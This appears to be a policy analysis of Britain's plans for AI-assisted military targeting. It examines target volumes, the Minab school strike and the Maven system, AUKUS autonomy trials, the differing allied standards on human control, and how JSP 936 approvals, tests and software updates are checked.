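Tollast and colleagues found little agreement about how much the Digital Targeting Web will change targeting. One senior policymaker told them that modern targeting policy is "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. Practitioners often had no common understanding of how their jobs would change, including which parts software would take over. The researchers conclude that it is too early to be sure existing policy is sufficient, because nobody has set out what the finished process will look like.

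Tollast and colleagues' main finding on delegation is that habits from the campaigns against terrorist groups would not suit a war with hundreds of strikes a day. Strikes in those campaigns were rare and took weeks to plan, so ministers and senior officials could follow the sensitive ones closely. They could not do so at that pace, especially over damaged communications. Mid-level and even junior commanders would have to approve most strikes, above all those on targets that appear suddenly. Ministers would then answer politically for decisions they had no part in, while pictures of the damage spread on social media within minutes. Tollast and colleagues think existing procedures allow for this delegation, and that the difficulty is getting ministers and commanders used to it.

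A number of practitioners in the study doubted the need for rigorous legal and ethical checks. They argued that Britain's enemies do not feel bound by the rules, so slowing down to comply creates an unacceptable risk on the battlefield. The study does not give a figure for how many held this view, so it does not show how common it is. Policy officials instead described the aim as increasing speed and capacity "while maintaining quality".

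The practitioners have a point about delay, because soldiers may die if an officer spends ten minutes checking an artillery battery that is shelling British troops. But the law of armed conflict binds the UK whatever its enemy does. Many checks also serve the army's own interests. Tollast and colleagues describe how false radio and radar signals could trick a fast-moving force into wasting ammunition, and why officers need to know where their own troops are before they fire.

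The study recommends clear frameworks for "meaningful human control and accountability" in automated targeting. Sylvia's November paper makes eight main recommendations, on matters such as budgets, standards, skills and testing. None is about the human role, and the closest is to balance assurance with operational pace.

### How long is there for each target?

The case for more speed begins with the number of targets in a large war. Tollast and colleagues suggest that a Russian combined arms army might present a British brigade with thousands of possible targets spread over thousands of square kilometres. One such army recently had 170 drone crews alone. JAPCC's *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* argues that NATO cannot currently attack hundreds of targets a day, and that digital systems could raise its capacity more than tenfold "without requiring more human targeteers",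 the staff who prepare targets.

Ten targeteers on duty at all times provide 240 hours of work a day. If the number of targets rose tenfold, from 50 a day to 500, the staff time available for each would fall from 4.8 hours to 29 minutes. The targeteers could maintain the quality of their work only if software could reliably take over about nine-tenths of it.

Slower and faster rates produce very different results:

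- At 500 targets a week, a headquarters working day and night has to deal with one every 20 minutes. That is enough for one person to look at recent images and consult a lawyer about the difficult cases.
- At 3,000 a day, one arrives every 29 seconds. RUSI reports that an unnamed European general wants to identify this many. Ten people deciding in parallel would have under five minutes for each.
- At 1,000 decisions an hour, there are 3.6 seconds for each. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* quotes an American estimate that a system could let small army teams make this many "tactical decisions", though many of those would not be decisions to attack.

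Judging a target can take much longer than five minutes. For example, soldiers may detect radio signals that suggest a Russian headquarters. The signals could be a decoy, and the estimate of their position gets less accurate with distance, so officers will usually want to check with a drone or satellite. The nearest drone may be busy. If the headquarters turns out to be in a town, they have to consider the people living around it, and might decide to jam its communications instead of bombing it. The web could shorten the wait for a drone, but officers would still need about as long to decide what to do.

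If each of the 3,000 daily targets needed half an hour of a person's time, the headquarters would need about 63 people on duty at all times, or nearly 190 working eight-hour shifts. Sorting the targets first could greatly reduce that number. If nine in ten were simple, such as tanks in open country, and needed one minute each, while the rest needed 30 minutes, the total would fall to 195 hours a day, which ten people on duty at all times could handle.

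Sorting targets is therefore the best way to deal with the number of them, but it also becomes the most dangerous step. A school wrongly recorded as a barracks would be classed as a simple target, and someone would have one minute to judge it.

Delegating decisions could also give people more time to judge each target. If 200 command posts shared the 3,000 targets, each would have to deal with one every 96 minutes. Something like this already happens in Ukraine, where the government says its DELTA system supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. At that rate there was a strike every 43 seconds across the country, but many crews were making decisions at the same time. But a junior commander in the field has less experience than headquarters staff and probably no lawyer to consult.

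More targets also mean more mistakes, even if people are as careful as before. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, points out that if, for illustration, 1% of 1,000 daily strikes went wrong, ten incidents a day could harm civilians. An army that carries out ten times as many strikes has to cut its error rate to a tenth to keep the number of mistakes the same.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the death toll at 175 or more. A United Nations mission later reported 157 deaths. Most of the dead were children.

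The school stood beside an Iranian military site and had once been part of it. Defense One (2026) reports that the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found the building had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016.

American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. The admiral in charge said such tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

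Reports disagree about what went wrong:

- People were to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gave this explanation in March, citing unnamed sources.
- The systems were badly connected. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note did not reach those who needed it because the systems did not share data.
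- The process was too fast. Defense One argues that Maven let targeting move more quickly than people could validate each step.
- People trusted the software too much. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg in September that some staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Drone Wars UK quotes the article, which also says that the military reassessed and approved more than a thousand potential targets in days, when similar work had taken weeks or months in earlier wars.

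These explanations are more compatible than they appear from the headlines. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises the same Bloomberg investigation and lists old intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and reliance on AI. Most likely, an old record described the school as military, and someone had noticed and recorded the change, but the people approving targets had neither that note nor the time to look for themselves. They may also have assumed that the software had checked.

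This is still provisional. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported retired general David Petraeus's view that a human had made the final decision. The article also cites Bloomberg's finding that Maven recommended the site. If both are right, having a person make the final decision did not prevent the strike on the school. That person could probably have prevented it by looking at a recent satellite image, since the school had brightly painted walls and visible sports facilities.

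Minab also does not prove that AI makes such mistakes more likely. Crootof (2026) compares it with two American strikes in Afghanistan, on a medical facility in 2015 and on misidentified people in 2021, which together killed at least 52 people. Armies also made terrible errors when they chose targets more slowly. To show that Maven made mistakes more frequent, investigators would need the number of mistakes per strike before and after its introduction, and nobody has published those figures.

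#### What Britain could take from it

The missed note is an argument for the Digital Targeting Web. The ministry wrote in the Challenge Book that British data is scattered across separate systems. A good network would bring an analyst's warning to the officer approving the strike. But the reports of misplaced trust show a risk, because officers who expect the network to gather everything may stop asking what it has missed.

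The United States has responded by tightening procedures and using more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that the command responsible for the strike now uses more AI to verify intelligence. Palantir has added a function to Maven that reviews the intelligence again and looks for reasons to reject a target. This is sensible, since it covers some of the checks that hurried people skip. But it is a real second check only if it uses different or newer information, because two programs that rely on the same ten-year-old record will both approve the school as a target.

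Minab is an imperfect guide to the British plans. The school was a fixed building, probably on a list prepared before the war. The Digital Targeting Web is meant to increase dynamic targeting, which means striking targets that emerge during operations. Information about a moving rocket launcher may be only minutes old, so outdated records are less of a danger. But officers will have far less time to judge the target, and nobody will have studied the surroundings beforehand.

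Britain's planned audit trails would also help after a mistake. When Airwars asked about particular American airstrikes for *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether they had involved AI. A British record could show what the software recommended, what the officer opened and how many seconds passed before approval. It could not show what the officer was thinking, but an approval after four seconds with the images unopened would be strong evidence that nobody had judged the target. The record would be much less useful if the ministry did not also find out who died. Overton's *Autonomous military targeting* (2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm.

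The ministry could use exercises to test human judgement before a war. It could add schools and clinics with outdated records to the target list, raise the rate from 500 targets a week towards 3,000 a day, and count how many of the schools and clinics officers catch. Sylvia recommends exercises at realistic scale to test data sharing, cooperation between systems and results on the battlefield. Those exercises could also show the rate at which officers stop noticing the schools and clinics, and the ministry could then set a limit below it.

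## Does work with the United States and Australia loosen the British standard?

Britain tests autonomous systems with the United States and Australia, which have their own rules on human involvement. Much of this work falls under Pillar II of AUKUS, a partnership the three countries formed in 2021. Pillar II covers advanced technologies such as AI, undersea drones, electronic warfare and hypersonic missiles.

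The joint work has not changed the wording of the British commitment. But the designers of shared software have to make assumptions about what people will check before an attack, and those assumptions may not hold for every country's forces.

### What the three countries have tested

Britain, the United States and Australia held their first joint AI trial in April 2023 at Upavon in Wiltshire. Breaking Defense's *The AI side of AUKUS* (2023) describes how joint teams directed the countries' systems as a swarm to detect and track military targets. Savage's *UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI trial* lists the vehicles involved, including a fixed-wing drone, an uncrewed ground vehicle, a Challenger 2 tank and an armoured vehicle of Eastern Bloc design.

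The Ministry of Defence also reported that the teams exchanged AI models between countries and retrained models in flight. A recognition model is software that has learned from labelled images to identify objects such as tanks. If it keeps missing tanks under camouflage nets, engineers can retrain it on new examples and send the improved version to a drone already in the air.

Letting allies retrain a shared model is useful, but it complicates the British approach, which relies heavily on testing before use. If an allied team retrains a model hours after British staff test it, the test results may no longer describe how it behaves. When a system's use changes, staff must review where people are involved under JSP 936. They may need to do the same when an ally changes the software, even if the use stays the same.

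Later trials covered longer distances and added simulated attacks. The Australian Department of Defence reports that in October 2024 operators in the United States controlled uncrewed systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, while operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast. During the exercise Talisman Sabre in July 2025, the partners used AI on air, land and sea systems to detect, disrupt and delay an amphibious landing. A military headquarters directed their personnel in simulated strikes. At the same exercise, jointly developed algorithms on an Australian patrol aircraft analysed data from sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. The algorithms helped the crew find submarines faster than people could alone.

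In March 2026 the three armies flew drones over Salisbury Plain in the Army Warfighting Experiment, a yearly British trial of new technology. Swarms were the main focus that year, according to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026). The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes the drones as "autonomously picking out targets" in woodland, and adds that soldiers from all three countries programmed them. "Picking out" could mean that the drones flagged possible targets for a person to judge, or that they selected which to attack. The difference matters because the British commitment applies to weapons that select and attack.

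People directed, controlled or programmed the machines in these trials, but there is little public detail about who approved what. The Australian list, for example, does not record whether someone approved each simulated strike at Talisman Sabre or only set limits beforehand. The trials are good evidence that the three countries' machines can work together, but weak evidence of how much control people would keep over them in battle.

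### From trials to equipment

Pillar II has so far produced more trials than equipment. The Australian Department of Defence's list of achievements up to July 2026 consists of exercises, experiments and test flights, and includes no jointly developed autonomous weapon in service.

On 30 May 2026, nearly five years after forming AUKUS, the partners announced their first "signature project", which will develop payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed underwater vessels. The UK government's *Cutting edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces* (2026) counted the day's announcements among its "significant milestones" under AUKUS. Possible uses include surveillance, mine clearance and strikes, and the first equipment should enter service from 2027, according to UKPOL's *AUKUS Partners Announce New Underwater Drone Project*. ADS, a British defence trade association, describes the payloads as interoperable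 across all three countries. Choosing one project with a delivery date suggests that the partners want to turn their trials into equipment their forces can use.

### The torpedo and the September partnership

On 13 September 2026, a British undersea drone launched an American torpedo off Scotland (Allison, 2026, *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland*). The drone, Excalibur, is 12 metres long. The torpedo was an exercise version of the Mk 48, which submarines use against ships and other submarines. Exercise torpedoes normally carry instruments instead of a warhead. *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) described a "live firing", which is accurate if it means only that the drone actually launched the torpedo.

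Engineers wanted to prove that the American weapon and the British vehicle were compatible mechanically, electrically and in software. We can therefore learn little from the launch about who would approve a real attack.

Weapons are harder to control under water than in the air, because radio barely travels through seawater and sound carries only small amounts of data. A submarine's crew can steer a Mk 48 torpedo through a thin wire that unrolls behind it. If a drone launches the torpedo, the wire leads back to the drone, so a person can steer the torpedo only if the drone has its own link to a ship or the shore. Without that link, somebody would have to choose the target before the drone left, or set limits within which the drone could choose. The sea has fewer civilians than a town, but ferries and merchant ships use the same waters as warships.

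The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced the firing on 22 September, along with the start of work on an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States. The Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce will work with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to detect threats to infrastructure, sea lanes and airspace, and to deliver "trusted, interoperable capabilities" faster. Those capabilities could include a weapon that chooses its own targets, although detecting threats does not require one.

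Burnham said he wanted AI "harnessed for good". Neither his statement nor the paragraphs announcing the partnership mention human control of weapons. The British standard still applies to British forces, as it does under the Avengers agreement with Ukraine, but the announcement gives officials no guidance on what to do if American practice differs.

### The three standards

| Country | Main wording | What it covers | Current text |
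|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement", which must result in "meaningful human control" | Weapons that identify, select and attack targets | Policy of 2022, with further explanation in 2024 |
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Directive of January 2023, with an update ordered in June 2026 |
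| Australia | A "system of control" | A weapon's whole life, from design to use | Paper for UN talks in 2019 |

The American standard comes from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and to test the weapons rigorously under realistic conditions. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the House of Lords, Watts called this standard "ambiguous and possibly elastic". The same criticism applies to the British standard, since officials in both countries have to decide what is appropriate.

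The United States does define an autonomous weapon, as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Under this definition, a drone that searches an area alone is an autonomous weapon, however well its limits suit the setting. The Lords committee proposed a very similar definition, which the British government rejected.

The Pentagon also has two categories for less autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "semi-autonomous" weapons with a human in the loop and "operator-supervised" ones with a human on the loop. The American rule defines more clearly which weapons it covers, but since 2024 Britain has set stricter requirements for what human involvement must achieve.

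Like the British commitment, the American directive leaves out most software that only recommends targets, because it excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

Australia told UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2019 that it controls weapons through many layers, including legal review, testing, training and rules of engagement. Britain similarly argues that humans are involved throughout a weapon's life. But soldiers need more specific guidance when software recommends a target. An article on The Cove offers five draft procedures for army units because formal doctrine does not yet provide them.

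The same article describes the policies of Australia's partners as worded differently but based on the same law. This is broadly right, although the United States, unlike Britain and Australia, is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It does accept many of the protocol's rules as customary law.

#### The American rule is due to change

As of March, the Pentagon had last updated the directive in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no new edition had been widely reported by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. Congress may also influence the update, since a Senate committee approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons in July (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate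 Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

The memorandum is meant to speed up the military's use of AI, which is a reason to expect a more permissive directive. But an update could also widen the rule. CSIS discusses treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would extend the American rule to targeting software that the British commitment leaves out. Britain's rule would then be looser in that respect.

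### A British drone, an American model and an Australian weapon

Suppose a British drone is watching a road during a joint operation. A recognition model trained by American engineers classifies an object as a rocket launcher. The drone sends the object's position to an Australian artillery battery, where an officer has two minutes to decide whether to fire.

Officials in each country could argue that their own part complies. The British drone carries no weapon, so the 2022 commitment does not appear to apply to it. The American model is not a weapon either. The Australian battery fires only when an officer orders it to, so a person is in the loop.

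However, the officer may know less about the reports than everyone supposes. Suppose the American engineers set the model to report anything that might be a launcher, because analysts in their own headquarters check every report. The model sends 100 reports a day, and 30 are wrong. The analysts would catch 25 of the wrong reports and pass on the remaining 75 reports, of which five, or about 7%, would be wrong. If the drone sends its reports straight to the Australian officer, 30% of them are wrong, but the officer may still believe that somebody has checked them.

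In this example, the Americans designed the model for a process with two human checks and the coalition used it in a process with one, though nobody lowered a standard. British staff could prevent the mistake by asking how the model's designers expected people to use it, and then either adding an analyst or making the model report only clearer cases. With the second remedy, the model would also miss more real launchers.

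The written standards could lead to different decisions if the partners also removed the officer's decision and let the battery fire at any launcher reported in a marked area. The drone, the model and the battery would then identify, select and attack targets together. An American commander might conclude that whoever marked the area had exercised appropriate judgment. A British commander would also have to ask whether limiting fire to launchers in that area resulted in meaningful human control, and might refuse to send reports from farmland where families were on the roads. An American reviewer might also find British testing too thin, since British staff can tailor the requirements of JSP 936 if they manage the added risk.

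#### Whose rules would apply?

Each country's forces would follow their own law, policy and rules of engagement, the orders that tell them when they may use force. The Australian officer would be responsible for the decision to fire and have to do everything feasible to verify the target. The British crew would need authority under British rules to pass it on, because they would be contributing to an attack. A state can also be responsible under international law if it knowingly helps another state act unlawfully, so Britain could not treat the strike as purely Australian.

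American rules would have the least effect if no American took part in the operation, even though American engineers had decided how the model recognised a launcher. If an American operator controlled the British drone from across the Atlantic, as the partners practised across the Pacific in 2024, that person would bring American rules of engagement into the operation as well. The US Department of Defense requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons to follow the applicable rules of engagement.

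### Do shared systems pull Britain towards the loosest partner?

Allies want their equipment to be interchangeable, which may put pressure on Britain to loosen its standard. After the torpedo firing, Allison quoted the head of the US Navy, Admiral Daryl Caudle, praising "true interchangeability". A force gains most from this if any sensor can pass a target to any weapon. If British officers take five minutes to check each target and American officers take one, staff at a joint headquarters will be tempted to send urgent targets to the Americans or press the British to hurry. Britain's standard could then fall in practice even if its written policy stayed the same.

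There is some evidence that British policy follows American policy. Watts wrote in April 2023 that Britain's position had "evolved in line with" Washington's, and pointed to shared themes in their documents and a joint proposal at the UN. But allies can agree without one influencing the other. Since then, Britain has rejected a definition close to the American one and told the UN that human involvement must result in meaningful human control. Watts recommended aligning the British definition with the American one. He thought this could help Britain contribute more to international debates on these weapons and strengthen its discussions with Washington. The American definition is broader than the British one, so moving towards the American position would not always loosen the British standard.

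The opposing claim is that national rules keep each country's standard separate, and it has good precedents. Britain and Australia have joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, and the United States has not. The treaty lets them fight alongside American forces but bars them from using the weapons themselves. In past coalition air campaigns, countries have appointed a "red card holder", an officer who can refuse to let their country's forces carry out a particular strike. The Australian Department of Defence promises that new technologies under Pillar II will be consistent with the partners' "respective" legal obligations and commitments, which suggests that the partners expect those to remain separate.

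These precedents work less well for AI. An officer can look up whether a shell is a cluster munition, but cannot tell from a symbol on a map how much human judgement went into identifying the target. A red card holder also needs time to study a strike, and would have very little in a headquarters that handles thousands of targets a day. The officer could still refuse whole categories, such as urban targets that only software has identified, but only if the network records how each target was found and keeps that record when countries share the target.

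National rules therefore protect the decision to fire better than they protect the information used to make it. Nothing published about the AUKUS trials shows that shared systems have moved Britain towards the standard of its least strict partner, though they plausibly will.

#### American software

Cole and Wilkinson describe worries in Westminster about an American "kill switch" and about growing dependence on an ally that some British policymakers do not trust. A kill switch would matter greatly in a war, but it would deprive Britain of a weapon rather than remove human control over one. The June memorandum does little to remove this worry. Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, reports that it bars companies from disabling models they have supplied to the US military. That ban does not stop the American government from cutting off Britain's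 software.

The greater risk to control over targeting is software that keeps working but behaves differently after an update. Britain has ordered the Switchblade 300, a small American attack drone. Watts reports that, according to its manufacturer, operators must approve each strike and can call it off, for example if a civilian appears. But company officials have said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". If so, a later version could need much less from its operator while looking the same from outside. Watts notes that outsiders generally cannot verify an operator's role in authorising a strike.

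Britain has put its own limits on American equipment before. Royal Navy ships have carried the Phalanx, an American gun that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles without immediate human supervision once its crew switches it to automatic. The crew decides when to switch it, so the Navy can apply British rules without rewriting the gun's software.

A recognition model is harder to limit with a switch, because its mistakes depend on its training. British staff would need to test each version where they expect to use it, adjust the confidence level required to report a target, and keep the old version until they had approved the new one. If the supplier did not allow this, American engineers would largely determine what the system shows to the person authorised to fire under British rules.

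## Who checks that a system meets the standard, and can the checks keep up?

Suppose the British Army wants to buy a drone that searches an area for armoured vehicles and attacks them while out of contact with its operators. A project team would have to rate its ethical risk, engineers would test it, lawyers would review it, and commanders would decide when troops could use it. The project team would also have to explain how people will control the drone, but no published rule sets a minimum level of control that anyone could check the explanation against.

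### Who approves the drone?

Under JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence requires staff to assess a project's ethical risk when it starts. They rate the risk by how serious a harm would be and how likely it is, and the rating determines who must approve the project. The Army itself can approve a drone rated minor or moderate. If the rating is major, the case goes to a central body such as the committee that approves the ministry's investments. Cases with the highest rating go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

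An armed drone does not automatically reach that level. The ministry says AI used to apply force merits "special attention", but staff have to refer such a project to the central AI policy unit only if its ethical risk is high enough. A drone whose cost is below the usual threshold can still go to ministers if its ethical risk is rated high.

The rating should measure the risk that remains when all the safeguards work as intended. Staff might rate a drone critical if it could attack without approval, but only moderate if a supervisor approved each attack. With a moderate rating, the Army could approve the drone without asking anyone more senior. If the supervisor turned out to have three seconds for each decision and approved everything, the real risk would be much higher than the rating. The promise of human involvement would have lowered the seniority of approval required without providing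 much control.

The risk assessment at this stage must cover the ministry's ethical principles, which include human control. The criterion is meaningful human control, but it has no threshold. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on how the rules are working, comes closer to a practical test by linking the human interventions a system needs to the legal obligations of the people involved. A supervisor approving attacks, for example, would need enough time and information to verify the target.

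According to the same report, the Responsible AI Senior Officers appointed by 17 defence organisations make sure their organisation has suitable procedures and submit a yearly statement backed by evidence. They do not test or certify individual systems. JSP 936 recommends but does not require an independent ethics check for large or ethically risky projects. A team can therefore get a lower-risk weapon approved without anyone outside the Army agreeing that its human involvement is adequate.

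### What do the tests have to show?

Engineers must test the AI across the conditions it was designed for, including unusual cases and those at the edge of its design. They must also set performance targets and show that the system meets them, with more confidence where failure would be more dangerous. They must keep training images separate from test images, because software can do well on images it has already seen and badly on new ones.

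To be 95% confident that a drone attacks the wrong vehicle in fewer than 1% of attacks, testers need about 300 independent trials in a row without a mistake. They can use recorded video to test the recognition software on thousands of vehicles in an hour, but trials of a complete attack, with a tired operator and a failing radio link, take far longer.

Users must take part in testing. Testing is the best opportunity to find out whether human involvement works, because testers can insert false targets and count how many the operator rejects. JSP 936 does not specifically require that experiment or set a pass mark for it, so a team could test the recognition software thoroughly and still learn little about whether people catch its mistakes.

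Safety regulators make separate checks, mainly to prevent accidents. The defence minister Luke Pollard describes the maritime regulations as the ministry's "health, safety and environmental framework" and says that work on regulating and classifying uncrewed vessels is continuing (Allison, 2026, *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress*). A regulator might properly approve a vessel that avoids collisions and stops safely when it loses contact, without considering how it chooses targets.

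### What do the lawyers ask?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons to determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. British military lawyers carry out these reviews, but the Ministry of Defence does not publish them.

No treaty specifically requires a person to approve each attack, so the lawyers consider human involvement mainly as a way to meet other duties, such as distinguishing soldiers from civilians. A sensible review would attach conditions to a weapon like the searching drone. JSP 936 requires staff to tell the relevant people about any controls that keep the use of a system lawful.

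JSP 936 also requires teams to seek legal advice at the start of a project and at relevant stages afterwards. The teams' analysis of how people and AI divide the work must provide evidence for the legal review. These requirements give lawyers a good opportunity to challenge a human role that exists only on paper. But under British policy, human involvement is also supposed to satisfy the ministry's ethical principles, so a lawyer who finds the drone lawful has not necessarily decided that it meets the whole commitment.

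### What do commanders have to decide?

Approval to buy a weapon is separate from permission to fire it. For a particular operation, a targeting directive sets out which targets forces may attack and who may authorise an attack. Rules of engagement also apply. A commander could ban the drone near villages or require a senior officer to approve every search area.

A commander can tailor the controls to the location far better than an official approving a purchase years earlier. However, rules written for crewed weapons may not make clear whether an officer who releases a drone is authorising one attack, every attack it makes in half an hour, or only the search. JSP 936 says staff "may" need to assess how AI affects operational authorities and rules of engagement, so the assessment is not always compulsory.

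The directives and rules of engagement for current operations are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they require an officer to judge human involvement separately. But if a commander moves a drone from open country to a town, the change of context should trigger JSP 936's check on human control again, even if the software is unchanged.

### When an update changes what was approved

Retraining can make a drone's recognition software better in one respect and worse in another. Suppose the original software recognises 90% of tanks and mistakes 2% of other vehicles for tanks, and that after retraining the figures are 95% and 4%. In an area with ten tanks and 100 other vehicles, the old version would on average flag nine tanks and two other vehicles, so 18% of the flagged vehicles would be mistakes. The new version would flag 9.5 tanks and four other vehicles, raising the share of mistakes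 to 30%. An engineer could truthfully report that the update finds more tanks, even though a commander would have good reason to reject it.

Retraining can also make software worse at something it used to do well, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Software retrained on hundreds of pictures of snowy fields might recognise fewer tanks in summer. But keeping the old version is not always safer, because it may stop recognising the enemy's tanks if the enemy starts covering them with metal cages.

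JSP 936 covers system updates fairly thoroughly. After an update, staff must test both old and new behaviour, involve users, and make sure they understand any change in risk. They must also repeat the ethical risk assessment if a material change to the system's scope or outputs suggests that the overall risk has changed. But they do not have to send every update back to the original approver. The published rules set no numerical threshold for a "material" change, such as a rise of one percentage point in false alarms.

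The duty to reconsider human control applies when the context of use changes, but it does not expressly cover software changes. In the example above, the officer watches the same road after the update but has to reject twice as many false reports. Staff should reconsider the human role in that case too. The general duties to test updates and manage their risk support this, but an explicit requirement would be clearer.

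The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to repeat a weapon's legal review if a modification changes the weapon's function. A small correction to a map would not require a new review, but software that lets a drone choose a new target after losing its first one clearly would, because it could turn a guided weapon into an autonomous one.

Models trained on Ukrainian data are also harder to check. JSP 936 requires a Responsible AI Senior Officer, or someone acting for them, to be satisfied that foreign AI or data meets British policy. Staff must also record where the data came from. British companies cannot download the images from Ukraine's Avengers platform, so the ministry may need other images to check a model independently. Those images should include the kinds of roads, farms and civilian vehicles found where British forces expect to use the model.

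### Can the checks keep up?

The 2025 defence review set much shorter times for placing contracts: two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades and three months for commercial technology. These are not deadlines for putting a weapon into use, so the checks can take longer. But the team needs to plan for those checks when it writes the contract. If it does not secure access to test data or the right to keep an old software version, officials may be unable to assess a later update properly.

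Staff shortages may limit the checks more than the rules do. In its 2025 report, the Ministry of Defence said the most significant challenge across all the senior officers' statements was the supply of qualified and experienced people. If the Army had 12 AI systems, updated each one monthly and needed a specialist team for two weeks per update, it would need about six teams working full-time. With three teams, it would have to delay half the updates or spend half as long testing each one.

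Some changes could speed up approval without weakening it. An approver could agree in advance that engineers may install an update if it passes the same tests, produces no more false alarms and does not expand the list of targets. Any other update would need fresh approval. Automated tests could check many routine updates, leaving people to examine the difficult ones.

The Ministry of Defence's current effort to simplify regulation concentrates on speed. In February 2026, it asked industry and others for evidence on the rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems and gave them three weeks to respond. Its *Review of MOD legislation governing autonomous systems* (2026) refers to innovation at "wartime pace". The detailed call for evidence, *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026), says regulation should be "as permissive and simple as possible".

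The ministry's six questions cover burdens, barriers and changes that would help the sector, but not human involvement or civilian harm. The ministry recognised "the imperative of safety" and welcomed answers on other subjects. The review mainly concerns safety and operational regulations, so making it easier to get permission to fly a test drone need not affect the rules on attacks. However, the ministry invited examples of any policy that adds time or cost, which could include JSP 936.

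Pollard told MPs in July that a bill before Parliament would help by creating regulatory sandboxes, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing, MPs told* (2026). A sandbox lets companies run defined tests under relaxed or special rules while a regulator monitors them. Sandboxes could improve checks on human control by giving companies more chances to test operators in realistic conditions. In October the government announced a new unit within the same reform programme. Its job is to reduce regulatory barriers and create clearer routes for testing, according to Browning's *Defence takes focus in UK Budget’s £400m drone commitment* (2026).

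Industry says the present rules are too slow, and Ukrainian companies touring Britain in June said the rules were holding back rearmament (Hill (2026), in *UK regs undermine rearmament, say Brave1 business leaders*). These companies have direct experience of a war in which drones change quickly, but they have a commercial interest in easier approval. The air regulator disputes that it blocks progress and says it has "always found a route to yes" (Allison (2026), in *We have always found a route to yes, says air regulator*). That is reassuring if the regulator sometimes requires major changes to an unsafe design before approving it.

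The ministry's £100m AI taskforce is a more direct concern. Drone Wars UK quotes ministers as giving it "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". The quotation does not specify which controls, so it does not prove that the taskforce can ignore JSP 936 or a legal review. The ministry could settle this by publishing the exemptions.

### What can outsiders see?

The Ministry of Defence set up its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021 to provide outside advice and challenge. Its members included academics, an arms-company engineer and a campaigner from Article 36. The ministry describes the panel as advisory, with no decision-making authority, so it could not block a weapon. But it did discuss difficult questions with people willing to disagree with officials.

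According to Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023), one member argued at an earlier meeting that ethical principles "couldn't be seen as obstacles". Drone Wars UK replied that principles are pointless if they never obstruct unethical conduct. Both can be partly right. Clear rules may help a team avoid mistakes and work faster, but they also have to stop some projects.

The Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel held its eleventh and last meeting on 3 December 2025. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) show that the panel had not met since February, so it held no meetings when the defence review was published or during the months of reorganisation that followed. Members asked to meet more often. They also said the review had missed an opportunity to recognise the ministry's responsibility for shaping law and norms on military AI.

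At the meeting, officials discussed updating the ministry's responsible AI policy. Panel members wanted the new text to say more about how people can disagree with a machine and to explain the human's legal and moral role. They also suggested tracking how several AI systems contribute to many small decisions before an attack. These practical suggestions address cases in which a final human approval may mean little.

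The ministry has since replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, which had not met by November 2026. The new group might eventually provide better technical advice, and it might still consider ethics even though the word has been dropped from its name. But for nearly a year after the panel's last meeting, neither body met to challenge the ministry's expanding use of military AI.

#### Requests for information

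Journalists and campaigners can ask for documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the ministry can refuse on grounds such as national security. Drone Wars UK says officials would not give it or national newspapers any details of three RAF programmes involving AI, called Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. Outsiders cannot tell from the names whether any of them has a role in targeting.

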